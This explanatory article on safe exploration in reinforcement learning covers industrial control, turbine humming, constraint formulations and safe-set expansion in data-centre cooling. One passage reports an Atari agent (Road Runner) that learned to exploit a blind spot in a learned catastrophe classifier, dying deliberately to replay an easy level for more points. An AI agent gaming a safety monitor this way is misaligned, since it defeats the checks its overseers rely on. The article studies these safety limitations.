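# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for industrial automation: how safe and unsafe actions are defined

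## Reinforcement learning in a plant, and three ways to call an action unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to control something by acting on it and recording what happens. At each time step, the agent receives the state, which in a plant means measurements of its current condition, and chooses an action, such as how far to open a valve. The plant moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to maximize the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting less than earlier ones.

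*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives temperature and concentration as typical states of a chemical process, and coolant flow or reactant feed as typical actions. An action's outcome is uncertain. In the paper's teaching example, high coolant flow has a 90% chance of taking a reactor from medium to low temperature and a 10% chance of leaving it at medium because of a disturbance. An agent that starts without a model of the plant has to learn these probabilities by trying actions, which is called exploration. Safe exploration is the problem of doing this without damaging equipment or hurting people.

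### Why a penalty comes too late

Epsilon-greedy is one of the simplest exploration rules. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action it currently estimates to be best, and with probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random. Suppose an agent chooses one of ten valve openings every minute, ε is 0.05, and one of the ten openings would damage the plant. Each minute, the probability that the agent randomly picks the damaging opening is 0.05/10, or 0.005. Over an eight-hour shift of 480 minutes, it makes 2.4 such picks on average, and the chance of a shift without any is 0.995 to the power 480, or about 9%. A smaller ε makes these picks less frequent, but one will still happen eventually if the agent keeps exploring.

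A large negative reward for the damaging action cannot prevent the first accident if the agent learns only from its own experience, because it has to take the action to discover the penalty. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made this argument in *Trial without Error* and then tested whether agents avoid catastrophes after they have been penalised, using three Atari video games in place of a dangerous plant. In each game they defined one outcome as a catastrophe; in Pong it was the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. For two of the games they set the penalty higher than anything the agent could earn in an episode (one run of the game), so that causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. Catastrophes became much rarer, but their rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

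Forgetting seems to explain the result in Pong. Once an agent avoids the bad region, its recent experience holds few examples of it, and further training of the neural network can overwrite what it learned. When Saunders and colleagues switched learning off in a trained agent and made it always take its top-rated action, it stopped attempting catastrophes. An agent that chose actions the same way but kept learning made about 8 attempts per 100 episodes. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes the same periodic return to catastrophic states even on toy problems. These networks were small by present standards, and agents trained with newer methods may well forget less. But whatever the network, the agent must still have an accident before it first learns to avoid one.

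The size of the penalty also has to be chosen. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) points out that combining reward and penalty into one score requires tuning the weights and doesn't guarantee that the agent will satisfy the constraint. If the penalty's weight is too low, the agent can get a higher score by breaking the limit. So the knowledge that an action is harmful has to come from something other than the agent's own accidents, whether a simulator or an engineer who writes down a limit.

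### Where the agent sits

A plant already has several layers of control before anyone adds a learning agent. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) issued with seven partner bodies in December 2025, describes these layers. Sensors and actuators, such as thermometers and valves, are at the bottom, with local controllers above them. Many of these controllers are meant to hold one measurement at a target value, called the setpoint. Most of those are PID controllers, which compute a correction from the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Above the controllers are the supervisory systems and screens that operators use to watch the process and step in. Setpoints come from people or from scheduling software that takes into account factors such as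 energy prices.

An interlock is an automatic device, separate from this hierarchy, that stops or limits equipment when a measurement passes a fixed value, regardless of what the other layers are doing. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes on plant security, lists safety instrumented systems for emergency shutdown as a separate type of system. Tripping interlocks is a poor way for an exploring agent to learn which actions are unsafe, because every trip halts production.

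An agent can drive a valve directly, or it can choose setpoints and leave the valve to a local controller. A cap on the valve opening limits the heat that goes in, while a cap of 85 °C on the setpoint limits only the target temperature, which the local controller may overshoot. However, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend setting thresholds at which the plant falls back to non-AI control.

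### The safe action set

Whether an action is safe depends on the state. Full steam may be harmless in a cold vessel but unsafe in one at 88 °C. The safe action set is therefore defined for each state, and contains the actions that still leave some way to satisfy every constraint from then on.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. A safety function φ(s, a) equals 1 if the software has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is within the limits and has at least one action that also passes. The second condition rules out actions that look safe now but allow no recovery.

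The set of actions verified as safe is usually smaller than the set that is actually safe, because a sound test never approves a harmful action but may reject a harmless one, which lowers performance. This guarantee requires a model that covers every safety-relevant behaviour of the real plant, including disturbances and measurement errors. Krasowski and colleagues state that the approach does not apply where no such model exists. In industry this condition matters most, because pipes foul and sensors drift, so a model that covered the plant in March may not cover it in October.

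Constraints can limit actions or states. An action constraint limits the command, so software can check the command before sending it. A state constraint limits what the plant does afterwards, so checking it requires a prediction. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction between explicit constraints, which have a formula that a computer can evaluate, and implicit ones, where the system is too complex for a formula and the check has to be learned. A limit on how far a valve opens is explicit, while a temperature ceiling in a vessel with a poorly understood reaction is usually implicit. Engineers mostly care about states, but they often write action constraints because they can check them.

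### Three rules for one vessel

In an invented example, a vessel processes liquid in four-hour batches. The agent acts once a minute. It can warm the vessel by opening a steam valve from 0 to 100% and by switching an electric heater on or off. The engineers write three rules, each in a different form.

**The valve never opens above 60%.** This is a hard limit, meaning that it must hold at every step. It is also an action constraint, so enforcing it takes one comparison. Choosing the number is harder. An engineer might have calculated 60% for the worst case, a nearly empty vessel with steam at full pressure, in which case the limit is needlessly strict for a full, cold one. If the calculation left out heat from the reaction, 60% may still be too much. A fixed cap only roughly approximates the safe action set, which changes from minute to minute. Hard limits can also apply to states. These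 are as easy to write as the valve cap but much harder to keep while learning. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of pressure in a chemical plant, where exceeding the maximum even once may cause an explosion.

**The liquid exceeds 90 °C in at most 1 batch in 100.** This is a chance constraint, a requirement to keep a limit with at least a stated probability:

P(temperature > 90 °C at any minute of the batch) ≤ 0.01

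The words "at any minute of the batch" mean that the rule limits the chance of overheating over the whole batch. If the rule instead allowed a 1% chance in each minute, and the minutes were independent, about 91% of 240-minute batches would overheat at some point. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole-run version, which requires the plant to stay inside the safe set from start to finish with probability at least 1 − δ.

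The whole-run version is hard to optimise directly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a common substitute, which limits the expected number of violating steps. The probability of any violation cannot exceed that number, so keeping the expected time above 90 °C to 0.01 minutes per batch satisfies the original rule. However, the substitute is overly cautious. If overheating lasts ten minutes whenever it happens, the substitute permits it in only 1 batch in 1,000, which is ten times stricter than the original rule. A chance constraint also treats 91 °C and 140 °C as the same violation. Where severity matters, engineers need a second limit or a measure based on the average of the worst cases.

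A **temporal constraint** is a requirement on the order, duration or frequency of events, such as a rule that once the heater switches off, it must stay off for 10 minutes. The agent can't tell from the current temperature whether it may switch the heater on, because that depends on what happened earlier. The standard fix is to add the relevant history to the state. Here, that is a counter that is set to 10 when the heater goes off and drops by one each minute, and "on" is outside the safe action set until the counter reaches zero. This turns the rule about history into an ordinary action constraint. For longer rules, engineers can write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", and software converts the formula into an automaton that tracks the history in place of the counter.

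The rules also interact, so the safe action set has to account for all the constraints together. Suppose the product spoils below 50 °C and the steam alone cannot hold that temperature. Switching the heater off at 52 °C breaks no rule at that moment, but it may leave the agent with no permitted way to save the batch.

### At every step or on average, during training or after

Much of the research literature uses a weaker requirement than any of these rules. Its usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping an expected total cost J at or below a threshold d. For the vessel, the cost could be minutes above 90 °C and the threshold half a minute per batch. A policy would meet this threshold if, on average, 99 of every 100 batches never exceeded 90 °C and the other spent 50 minutes above it, because the mean is half a minute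 per batch.

Bloor and colleagues call this statistical safety, meaning that constraints are met on average, and contrast it with hard safety, meaning that constraints are met at every time step. A chance constraint fits neither label well, because it allows some violations but limits how many batches may have one. If the allowed probability of a violation is reduced to zero, it becomes a hard constraint.

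Their other distinction concerns when the constraints hold: during training, while the agent explores, or in deployment, once the policy has settled. A widely used family of algorithms shows why the two come apart. These methods put a price λ on the cost and adjust it as they learn:

λ ← λ + α(J − d)

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The price goes up only when the measured cost is over the threshold. An agent that starts with a low price therefore learns to respect the constraint by first breaking it, which is the penalty problem again in a more careful form.

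Process plants typically need hard safety during both training and operation, according to Bloor and colleagues, while standard methods mainly offer statistical safety for finished policies. A literature search by Krasowski and colleagues returned 620 papers, of which 47 gave hard guarantees in both phases. Training in a simulator keeps accidents during learning out of the real plant, but the safety of the finished policy then depends on the simulator's accuracy. An agent that keeps learning in the real plant remains in the training phase.

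### Acting on the boundary

Software can enforce a safe action set in three ways. Masking removes unsafe actions from the agent's options, so the vessel's agent can choose only openings from 0 to 60%. Replacement lets the agent choose freely and swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, such as the opening that an existing, trusted controller would have used. Projection moves an unsafe choice to the nearest safe one, so a request for 75% becomes 60%.

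The choice among projection, masking and replacement affects what the agent learns. Projection concentrates the agent's experience at the edge of the safe set, because it moves every unsafe action there. Masking helps little if the software can verify only one or two actions in time. Krasowski and colleagues compared all three on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance over five learning algorithms. Adding a reward penalty each time the safety check intervened improved training further, so penalties are useful once something else prevents the harm.

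None of the three can correct a badly drawn set. Saunders and colleagues also tried blocking catastrophic actions, first with a human overseer and then with a classifier trained on the overseer's decisions. This prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, an early version of the classifier worked for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there to be killed, a position the classifier apparently did not recognise as dangerous. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the easy first level, so it earned more points from deaths that the classifier failed to block.

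## A gas turbine: sorting actions by whether the plant can still recover

A gas turbine burns fuel in a combustion chamber and uses the hot gas to drive a generator. Operators want as much power as possible, but at high output the combustion can start to oscillate, which engineers call humming. Heavy humming damages the machine. In 2008, four researchers at Siemens used this problem to work out what an agent must know before it tries an untested action. Their paper, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues), sorts actions by whether the plant can still recover from them.

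### Fatal, supercritical, critical, safe

The definitions start from the reward. The engineers choose a threshold τ, and any step with a reward below τ counts as damage. Everything else follows from that one number:

- An action is fatal if it can produce a reward below τ straight away.
- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal step never follows. An action is supercritical if it can lead to such a state.
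- A state is critical if there is still a way out but at least one available action is fatal or supercritical. An action that can lead to a critical state, and to nothing worse, is critical too.
- A state is safe if none of its actions is fatal or supercritical. A safe action leads only to safe states.

"Can" here means with any probability above zero. Hans and colleagues do not call a critical action safe, even though recovery is still possible after it. Their "safe" label therefore covers fewer actions than the safe action set, which would include such an action. A plant in a critical state is unharmed, but the agent's next choice matters.

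A policy is safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states and brings the plant from any critical state back to a safe one in a finite number of steps, none of them fatal. For safe exploration, Hans and colleagues require that a safe policy exist for the plant and that exploration begin in a safe state.

### A turbine in three equations

BurnSim, the test problem in the paper, is a much simplified turbine. Its state has two numbers, fuel f (from 0 up to but not including 1) and humming h (0 or more). At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it, or raises it by 0.05. If f′ is the new fuel level, the new humming and the reward are:

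h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

The first equation multiplies the humming by 2f′ at each step, so the humming grows when the fuel level is above 0.5 and dies away, down to a floor of f′/5, when it is below 0.5. The reward rises with the square of the fuel, which stands for power, and falls with the square of the humming above its floor. The threshold τ is −1.

The reward formula gives a turbine at fuel 0.8 and humming 5 a reward of 2.56 − 0.94, or about +1.6, which is far above the threshold. Lowering the fuel takes the turbine to fuel 0.75 and humming 7.5, with a reward of 0.09. Keeping the fuel constant gives 0.10, and raising it gives 0.11. A one-step check would pass all three actions. But the state is already supercritical, because whichever action the agent picks, every action at the following step is fatal. Even the least bad course, lowering the fuel twice, ends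 at humming 10.5 and a reward of −2.33.

At fuel 0.8 and humming 1, the turbine can still recover. If the agent lowers the fuel at every step, the humming keeps rising through 1.5, 2.1, 2.73 and 3.28 because the fuel is still above 0.5. The humming peaks at 3.60 and then falls, and the reward never comes near −1.

Suppose the agent raises the fuel once and then starts to lower it. The humming is 1.7 after the increase, then 2.72, 4.08, 5.71, 7.43 and 8.91. It reaches 8.91 at fuel 0.60, where the reward is −1.65. No other response is better, because the agent has to pass through every level in between to get the fuel below 0.5, and each level multiplies the humming by more than one. If the agent stays above 0.5, the humming grows without limit.

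The table compares the three first actions from this state. The third column gives the lowest reward that occurs if a simple controller then takes over, lowers the fuel to 0.4 and holds it near that level.

| First action at fuel 0.8, humming 1 | Reward for that step | Lowest reward to come | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the fuel | 2.18 | 0.39 | critical |
| Keep the fuel | 2.48 | −0.28 | critical |
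| Raise the fuel | 2.80 | −2.76 | supercritical |

The action that makes damage to the turbine unavoidable has the highest immediate reward, so immediate reward is not a reliable guide to safety. Looking a fixed number of steps ahead would not be reliable either, because damage comes on the second step in the first example and on the sixth in this one. A usable check has to determine whether some way of acting keeps the plant within limits from then on.

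The agent also can't maximize its reward by avoiding high fuel. Holding fuel at 0.5 with the humming at its floor earns exactly 1.0 per step, while the best possible policy averages 1.166. No step can earn more than 4f′², so averaging above 1.0 requires some time with fuel above 0.5, where the humming grows. The best approach is to raise fuel above 0.5 and then lower it in time.

### Estimating the worst that is still to come

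Anyone can compute the third column of that table from BurnSim's equations. The equations of a real plant are unknown, and Hans and colleagues write that a safety function "can hardly be specified in advance," so their agent learns one from data.

The method needs a backup policy, which is a controller trusted to return the plant to familiar, safe states. Many plants already have one in the basic controller that ran them before. Each time the agent tries an action and the backup then takes over, the agent records the lowest reward that occurred. From these records it fits a function that predicts the lowest reward for any state and action. For BurnSim this was a quadratic function of fuel and humming, fitted to nearby records. Before trying something new, the agent checks whether the predicted lowest reward is above τ.

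Whether an action is safe therefore depends on both the plant and the backup. If the backup held the fuel for one step before starting to lower it, the lowest reward after "keep the fuel" at fuel 0.8 and humming 1 would drop from −0.28 to −2.33. The agent would then have to reject an action that is safe with a faster backup.

The extrapolation is probably the weakest part. As long as exploration goes well, the agent never receives a reward below −1, so it has to predict where the fatal region begins using only examples from outside that region. Hans and colleagues list error estimation for the safety function among their open questions.

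Where no trustworthy controller exists, the agent has to learn a backup as well. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable for this, because it maximises a sum of rewards, and in a sum many good steps can outweigh one disastrous one. The usual rule for the value Q of an action is the Bellman equation. It sets Q equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

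Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Hans and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum, and the expectation with the worst next state that can occur:

Qmin(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r, max Qmin(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action, Qmin, is now the lowest reward that will follow it, assuming the best possible behaviour from then on. At fuel 0.8 and humming 5, the ordinary reward for lowering the fuel is +0.09, but Qmin is −2.33 or less. A backup policy that always picks the action with the highest Qmin is as cautious as possible.

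The equation has more than one solution, which Hans and colleagues only hint at when they ask for a "non-trivial" one. In a problem with finitely many states, any constant lower than every reward also satisfies the equation, because the minimum of r and that constant is the constant. A learning method can therefore converge to a wrong solution. Fisac and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by adding a discount factor, according to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the discounted solution as a good approximation but not an exact one.

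Equations of this form are now standard in reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can still avoid failure. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, uses V(s) = min{h(s), max V(s′)}, where h(s) is a measure separate from the reward that turns negative when the system fails. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that solving such an equation yields the largest set of states from which an agent can keep the constraints, and that the agent needs to take the safest action only at the edge of that set and can pursue reward inside it.

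### Exploring level by level

Hans and colleagues consider the problem essentially solved once the agent has a safety function and a backup. They add a rule about the order of exploration so that the agent widens the explored region gradually. The starting state has level 0. Any new state the agent reaches by trying an action from a level-0 state gets level 1, and so on. A state it discovers while the backup is in control gets the same level as the state before it. The agent tries every action it considers safe at one level before moving to the next.

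To do this, the agent must be able to return to states that still have untried actions. In one version, it built a graph of the states it had seen and searched for a path. This works only when the plant is deterministic and has few states, so the humming was rounded to the nearest 1/50. In the other version, the agent grouped similar states and used ordinary reinforcement learning to learn how to reach the target states, with a reward of 1 for arriving.

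The paper reports one experiment with each version. The first used graph search and a ready-made backup, a rule that raises the fuel at or below 0.4 and lowers it otherwise. The second used the grouped states and a backup that the agent had learned from a teacher's run of 324 steps. Neither experiment produced a fatal step, and both covered large parts of the region that an agent can safely explore. Hans and colleagues then computed control policies from the collected data in two ways. One was dynamic programming, which works backwards through the recorded states and treats an unknown state like its nearest known neighbour. The other was Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, which trains a neural network on the same data.

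| Average reward of the resulting policy | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Neural Fitted Q-Iteration | 1.166 | 1.166 |
| Best possible policy | 1.166 | 1.166 |

The agent in the second experiment explored a smaller area. Hans and colleagues attribute this to the short teacher run, which produced a backup that let the reward fall lower than necessary. The safety function predicts what happens under the backup, so it rejected actions from which a better backup could have recovered. The slow backup in the example above has the same effect. This explanation is plausible, although the two experiments also differed in how the agent navigated. The smaller area reduced the reward by about 3% with dynamic programming but did not reduce it with the neural network, which generalised better. However, BurnSim has only two state variables,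 and Hans and colleagues left plants with many variables as an open problem.

### Three assumptions that a plant may not meet

BurnSim uses a single reward for both power and damage, so harm counts only if it shows up in that reward. At fuel 0.8 the reward falls below −1 only when the humming passes 9.6, whereas at fuel 0.4 the limit is 6.5. Heavier humming is therefore allowed at higher output, though it seems unlikely that a combustion chamber can withstand more humming when it produces more power. A separate safety measure like the one in *CrossSafe* avoids this problem.

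Slow damage is harder to capture. idw's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a Siemens press release about turbine control, describes combustion oscillations that cause material fatigue and increase wear. Fatigue builds up over many hours, even if no single hour looks alarming, so a threshold on the reward for a single step cannot detect it. The engineers would have to add accumulated wear to the state, which requires a way to estimate it.

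**Safe exploration requires a safe starting state and a safe way back.** A running turbine with a proven controller may not meet this requirement, because the controller has been tested only in the states it normally produces, and exploration takes the plant into others. The ready-made backup in BurnSim, for example, doesn't take humming into account. It works from fuel 0.8 and humming 1 but fails at humming 5, where nothing else works either. Engineers who rely on an existing controller need to know how far from normal operation it still works.

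Under the definitions, any positive probability of crossing a limit makes an action fatal. This works in BurnSim because the simulator is deterministic, so each action has one result. If even slight Gaussian noise were added to the humming, every action would have some chance, perhaps one in a trillion, of pushing it past any limit. Every action would then be fatal and no state would be safe. The definitions still work if the noise has a known upper bound. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* gives the same condition for the modern equations, which are rigorous only for deterministic systems or ones with known bounds on the uncertainty.

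In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue that requiring near-certain safety is too restrictive for most environments, because some unlucky sequence of events can always break the system. They instead let the user choose a probability δ. A policy is δ-safe if, whenever someone stops the experiment, the agent can return to its home state with probability at least δ. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on all large cases, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is faster to check.

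They also object that the 2008 method judges safety by the best estimate of how the plant behaves and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. One of their examples shows why this uncertainty matters. An agent can move to a state from which the only way back is either up or down, each with probability one half. Although a way back certainly exists, no single plan is certain to find it. An operator who is unsure whether more or less cooling will calm a reaction faces the same problem.

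Moldovan and Abbeel also have a more basic objection, which is to sorting single actions at all. Once some risk is allowed, safety depends on how often the agent repeats an action, because small risks add up, as they do in epsilon-greedy exploration. They conclude that only whole policies can be safe or unsafe. This objection doesn't apply to the four classes of Hans and colleagues because they allow no risk at all, which is also why they don't work in a noisy plant.

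### What Siemens put on real turbines

Hans and colleagues ended by saying that they aimed to apply their method to a real plant. Siemens Energy later sold a controller that relies on recorded data. The company's *GT Auto Tuner* page says the controller adjusts combustion continuously, and credits Steffen Udluft, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, and Volkmar Sterzing with a way to learn control from a small amount of such data. A Siemens Energy executive says in Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines* that this was needed because a turbine would have had to run for around 100 years to produce the amount of data then usual in reinforcement learning. He reports that five turbines at a power station in Dubai have the controller, while *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) puts the number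 at four.

*Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (2017) explains the reasoning behind this approach. In some plants, safety rules out learning during operation because it would require exploration, so training uses past operating data instead. This removes the danger of exploring, but the data reveal little about settings that no earlier controller used. The 2017 press release suggests that learning and operation weren't completely separate in practice. It says GT-ACO, a Siemens turbine optimiser of the time, needed a few weeks of learning on each turbine before it could make useful changes by itself.

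### From a backup controller to a planner

Researchers who kept working on exploration tried to remove the parts that an engineer has to supply. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) drops the reward threshold and treats a state as risky if it is unfamiliar. The agent stores states it has met, each with the action it took, and counts a new state as known if it lies within a distance θ of a stored one. In known states it takes the stored action plus a little random noise, whose size, σ, sets how much risk the agent takes. In unknown states a baseline controller takes over until the plant returns to a known state.

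In a simulated car-parking task, σ = 0.0009 caused no collisions but hardly improved on the baseline controller. Raising σ to 0.09 gave the highest total reward but also caused an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 trials. Values above 0.09 caused more collisions and earned less reward. García and Fernández accept this trade-off, writing that an agent trying to improve on its baseline will inevitably enter unknown regions where it may fail. A failure in about one of every six trials may be tolerable for a simulated car, but it would rule out σ = 0.09 for a turbine.

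Even at the most careful setting, σ = 0, the agent collided repeatedly when the random error in the steering was tripled. It was not exploring on purpose, but the disturbances carried it out of the known region.

In BurnSim, a familiar state can be one action away from a state the turbine cannot recover from. Suppose the agent knows the state at fuel 0.8 and humming 1 well. It tries a small variation, raising the fuel by one notch, then notices that the new state is unfamiliar and hands over to the baseline controller, but by then the controller cannot save the turbine. Hans and colleagues check an action before the agent takes it, while García and Fernández check the state after the agent has arrived. The later check works only if a margin of recoverable states surrounds the known region. García and Fernández acknowledge that where the known region borders the failure region, the agent will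 often cross into failure.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) uses no backup controller. Its agent starts from a few known safe states and visits a new one only if it can also return from there through states it has already classified as safe. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a neural network as a backup controller alongside ready-made ones, and its safety guarantee holds however badly the network performs at the start of training.

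Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, define safety entirely as the ability to return. Many methods assume a safety oracle, a source that labels a given state as safe or unsafe. Pflueger and Everett replace it with a simulator and a planner. The agent proposes an action, and the simulator computes the state that would follow. The planner then simulates many sequences of further actions, looking for one that leads back to within a distance δ of the state before the proposed action. (This δ is a distance, unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's, which is a probability.) If the planner finds one, the agent takes the proposed action. If not, the agent proposes another, and after a set number of failures it abandons the run.

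In a test with a simulated vehicle among obstacles, Pflueger and Everett compared the planner's verdicts with the true answer over 300,000 random runs of up to ten steps. With a tight tolerance of 0.075 the two disagreed 264,064 times, and with 0.15 they disagreed 27,974 times. Every disagreement was a safe action that the planner rejected. They then trained agents on a task of balancing a pole on a cart:

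| Pole-balancing agent | Final reward | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 77.3% |
| Learned estimate of reversibility | 539 | 35.1% |
| Safety oracle | 538 | 0% |
| Planner | 534 | 0% |

The planner was as safe as the oracle and gave up almost no reward. In a second task, steering around a sinkhole, it again had no violations but earned a reward of 843, compared with 959 for an unprotected agent.

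These results assume, first, that the simulator is deterministic and matches the real system and, second, that unsafe states are inescapable, so that a way back proves that nothing has broken. BurnSim as written violates the second assumption because its equations let the humming die away after a fatal step, as though the turbine had survived. A planner could therefore approve raising the fuel at 0.8 after finding a route back along which the real turbine would already have broken. To prevent this, an engineer would have to decide what counts as breaking and program the simulator to stop when it happens. This would move the safety limit from the controller into the simulator, where it may be harder to notice.

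The planner's return test is also stricter than the recovery test of Hans and colleagues, because the plant must be able to get back to the state it just left, not just to some safe state. A turbine can do this, since operators can raise and lower its fuel repeatedly. In a batch reactor that has used up part of its reactants, no sequence of actions can restore the earlier state, so a planner with a tight tolerance would reject even the normal course of the batch.

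## A data-centre fan coil and a vehicle test bench: widening the safe range from one known safe setting

Hans and colleagues relied on a backup controller to rescue the turbine after a risky action. Some plants have a simpler safeguard, one setting that operators know is safe for as long as they hold it. In a data centre, they can run the fans and the chilled water near their maximum, which wastes energy but keeps the air cold. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, start from such a setting and calculate how far an agent may move away from it. They worked at Google and had its data centres in mind.

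Their example is a fan coil, which blows hot air returning from the servers over pipes of chilled water. The agent sets the fan speed and the water flow, and a typical limit is a maximum temperature for the cold air that comes out.

### From one setting to a ball of settings

The agent assumes that the plant is linear, with

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

where x is the list of current measurements, u the list of settings and x′ the measurements one step later. The matrices A and B hold the strength of each effect, and the agent doesn't know them. It varies the settings a little, records what happens and fits A and B by least squares. The fit comes with an error bound ε. With a chosen confidence, 95% in the experiments, the true matrices lie within a distance ε of the estimate. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times the data.

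The agent then treats every model within ε of its estimate as possible, and accepts a set of settings only if the limit holds under all of them. An invented example with a single temperature shows how much a small error matters. Suppose that

next temperature = a × temperature + 3 − 0.1u

where u is a cooling level from 0 to 10 and the limit is 25 °C. If a is exactly 0.90, a constant level u leads to a final temperature of 30 − u, so any level from 5 upwards is safe. If a could be as high as 0.91, the agent has to keep the level at 7.5 or above. If a could be 0.92, only full cooling is left. An error of about 2% uses up the whole range, because a is close to 1 and the error builds up from step to step.

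When the agent adjusts two variables, the accepted set is a disc around the known safe setting, and with more variables it is a ball. Lu and colleagues require the system to stay within the limit under every sequence of settings drawn from the ball, because an agent learns little unless it varies its settings. Checking only the next step would not be enough, for the same reason as with the turbine.

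### Safe on average, or with a stated probability

The definitions cover runs of T steps from a given starting state. If s is the limit and x_τ the measurement after τ steps, a sequence of actions is safe in expectation if

E[x_τ] ≤ s for every τ from 1 to T

and safe with probability at least 1 − γ if

P(x_τ ≤ s for every τ from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − γ

A set of actions is a safe action region, in either sense, if every sequence of T actions drawn from it is safe in that sense. The agent can explore using any actions from such a region for T steps without further checks.

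Safety in expectation is much the weaker of the two. If the expected temperature is exactly at the 25 °C limit and the noise is symmetric, the real temperature exceeds the limit about half the time. Suppose the noise in the invented example has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C per step. The temperature's standard deviation around its expected value then settles at about 1.15 °C. To keep the chance of any violation in 20 steps below 1%, Lu and colleagues would divide that 1% equally among the steps, allowing 0.05% for each. The expected temperature must then stay about 3.8 °C below the limit. Even if a is known to be exactly 0.90, this margin raises the lowest permitted cooling level from 5 to about 8.8. The guarantee covers a single run, so the chance of a violation grows if the agent repeats the run many times.

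### Searching for the worst case

To test a ball, the software searches for the model and action sequence that together drive the temperature highest. It starts from a random combination and adjusts A, B and the actions in turn, raising the temperature each time. If the temperature exceeds the limit, the software rejects the ball. Otherwise it doubles the radius and tests again. Once a ball fails, the software narrows the search to find the largest radius that passes.

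This search is approximate and can get stuck before it reaches the true worst case, so an accepted ball may contain a harmful sequence. Lu and colleagues also derived a formula that errs on the side of caution, but they considered it too conservative and used the search instead.

### The simulated fan coil

The tests used a simulated fan coil, with a model adapted from a cooling system at Google. The model had two controls and five state variables, one of which had a limit. The agent acted every 30 seconds, and each trajectory lasted 20 steps, or ten minutes.

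One experiment centred the search on the true model and varied only the assumed error. The largest accepted ball of settings shrank as the error grew. Above a relative error of about 2.15%, only the known safe setting was left, so an agent needs a model of this plant accurate to within about 2% before it may try any other setting.

It cannot reach that accuracy by holding one setting, because that provides no data on the effect of changing it. The search algorithm therefore assumes that a small ball of settings is safe from the start, with a radius of 0.1 in the experiments. So engineers need to know a small safe range in advance, which is slightly more than one safe setting.

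The other experiment compared exploring in one growing ball with exploring in up to 14 balls. A single ball has to stop growing at the nearest edge of the safe range, even if there is room in other directions. New balls centred on the surface of existing ones can extend into that room, and the more varied data improve the model faster.

| After 20,000 samples | One ball | Up to 14 balls |
|---|---|---|
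| Actual model error | 0.0075 | 0.0045 |
| Error bound available to the agent | 0.0305 | 0.0224 |

The agent cannot observe the actual error, so it has to use the bound to size its balls. With many balls, the bound was about five times the actual error, so the agent was far more cautious than the quality of its model required.

Collecting 20,000 samples on one fan coil takes 166 hours, or about a week. This excludes the time a real unit would need at the known safe setting to return to the same starting state before each episode. Lu and colleagues point out that a data centre has many fan coils, which could share the exploration.

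Both experiments tested only safety in expectation. The paper reports ball sizes and model errors, but not how often the simulated temperature crossed its limit. The simulated plant was also linear, so it met the main assumption by construction. In a real fan coil, heat removal depends on airflow multiplied by a temperature difference, so a linear model is accurate only near the settings where the agent fitted it.

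### Safe sets without a model of the plant

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that treats each setting as one experiment that returns a noisy score. It doesn't use equations for how the plant moves from one state to the next. A setting is safe if its true score is at least a threshold h. In the original version, the score is the reward itself, as it was for the turbine. Later versions also allow separate safety measures.

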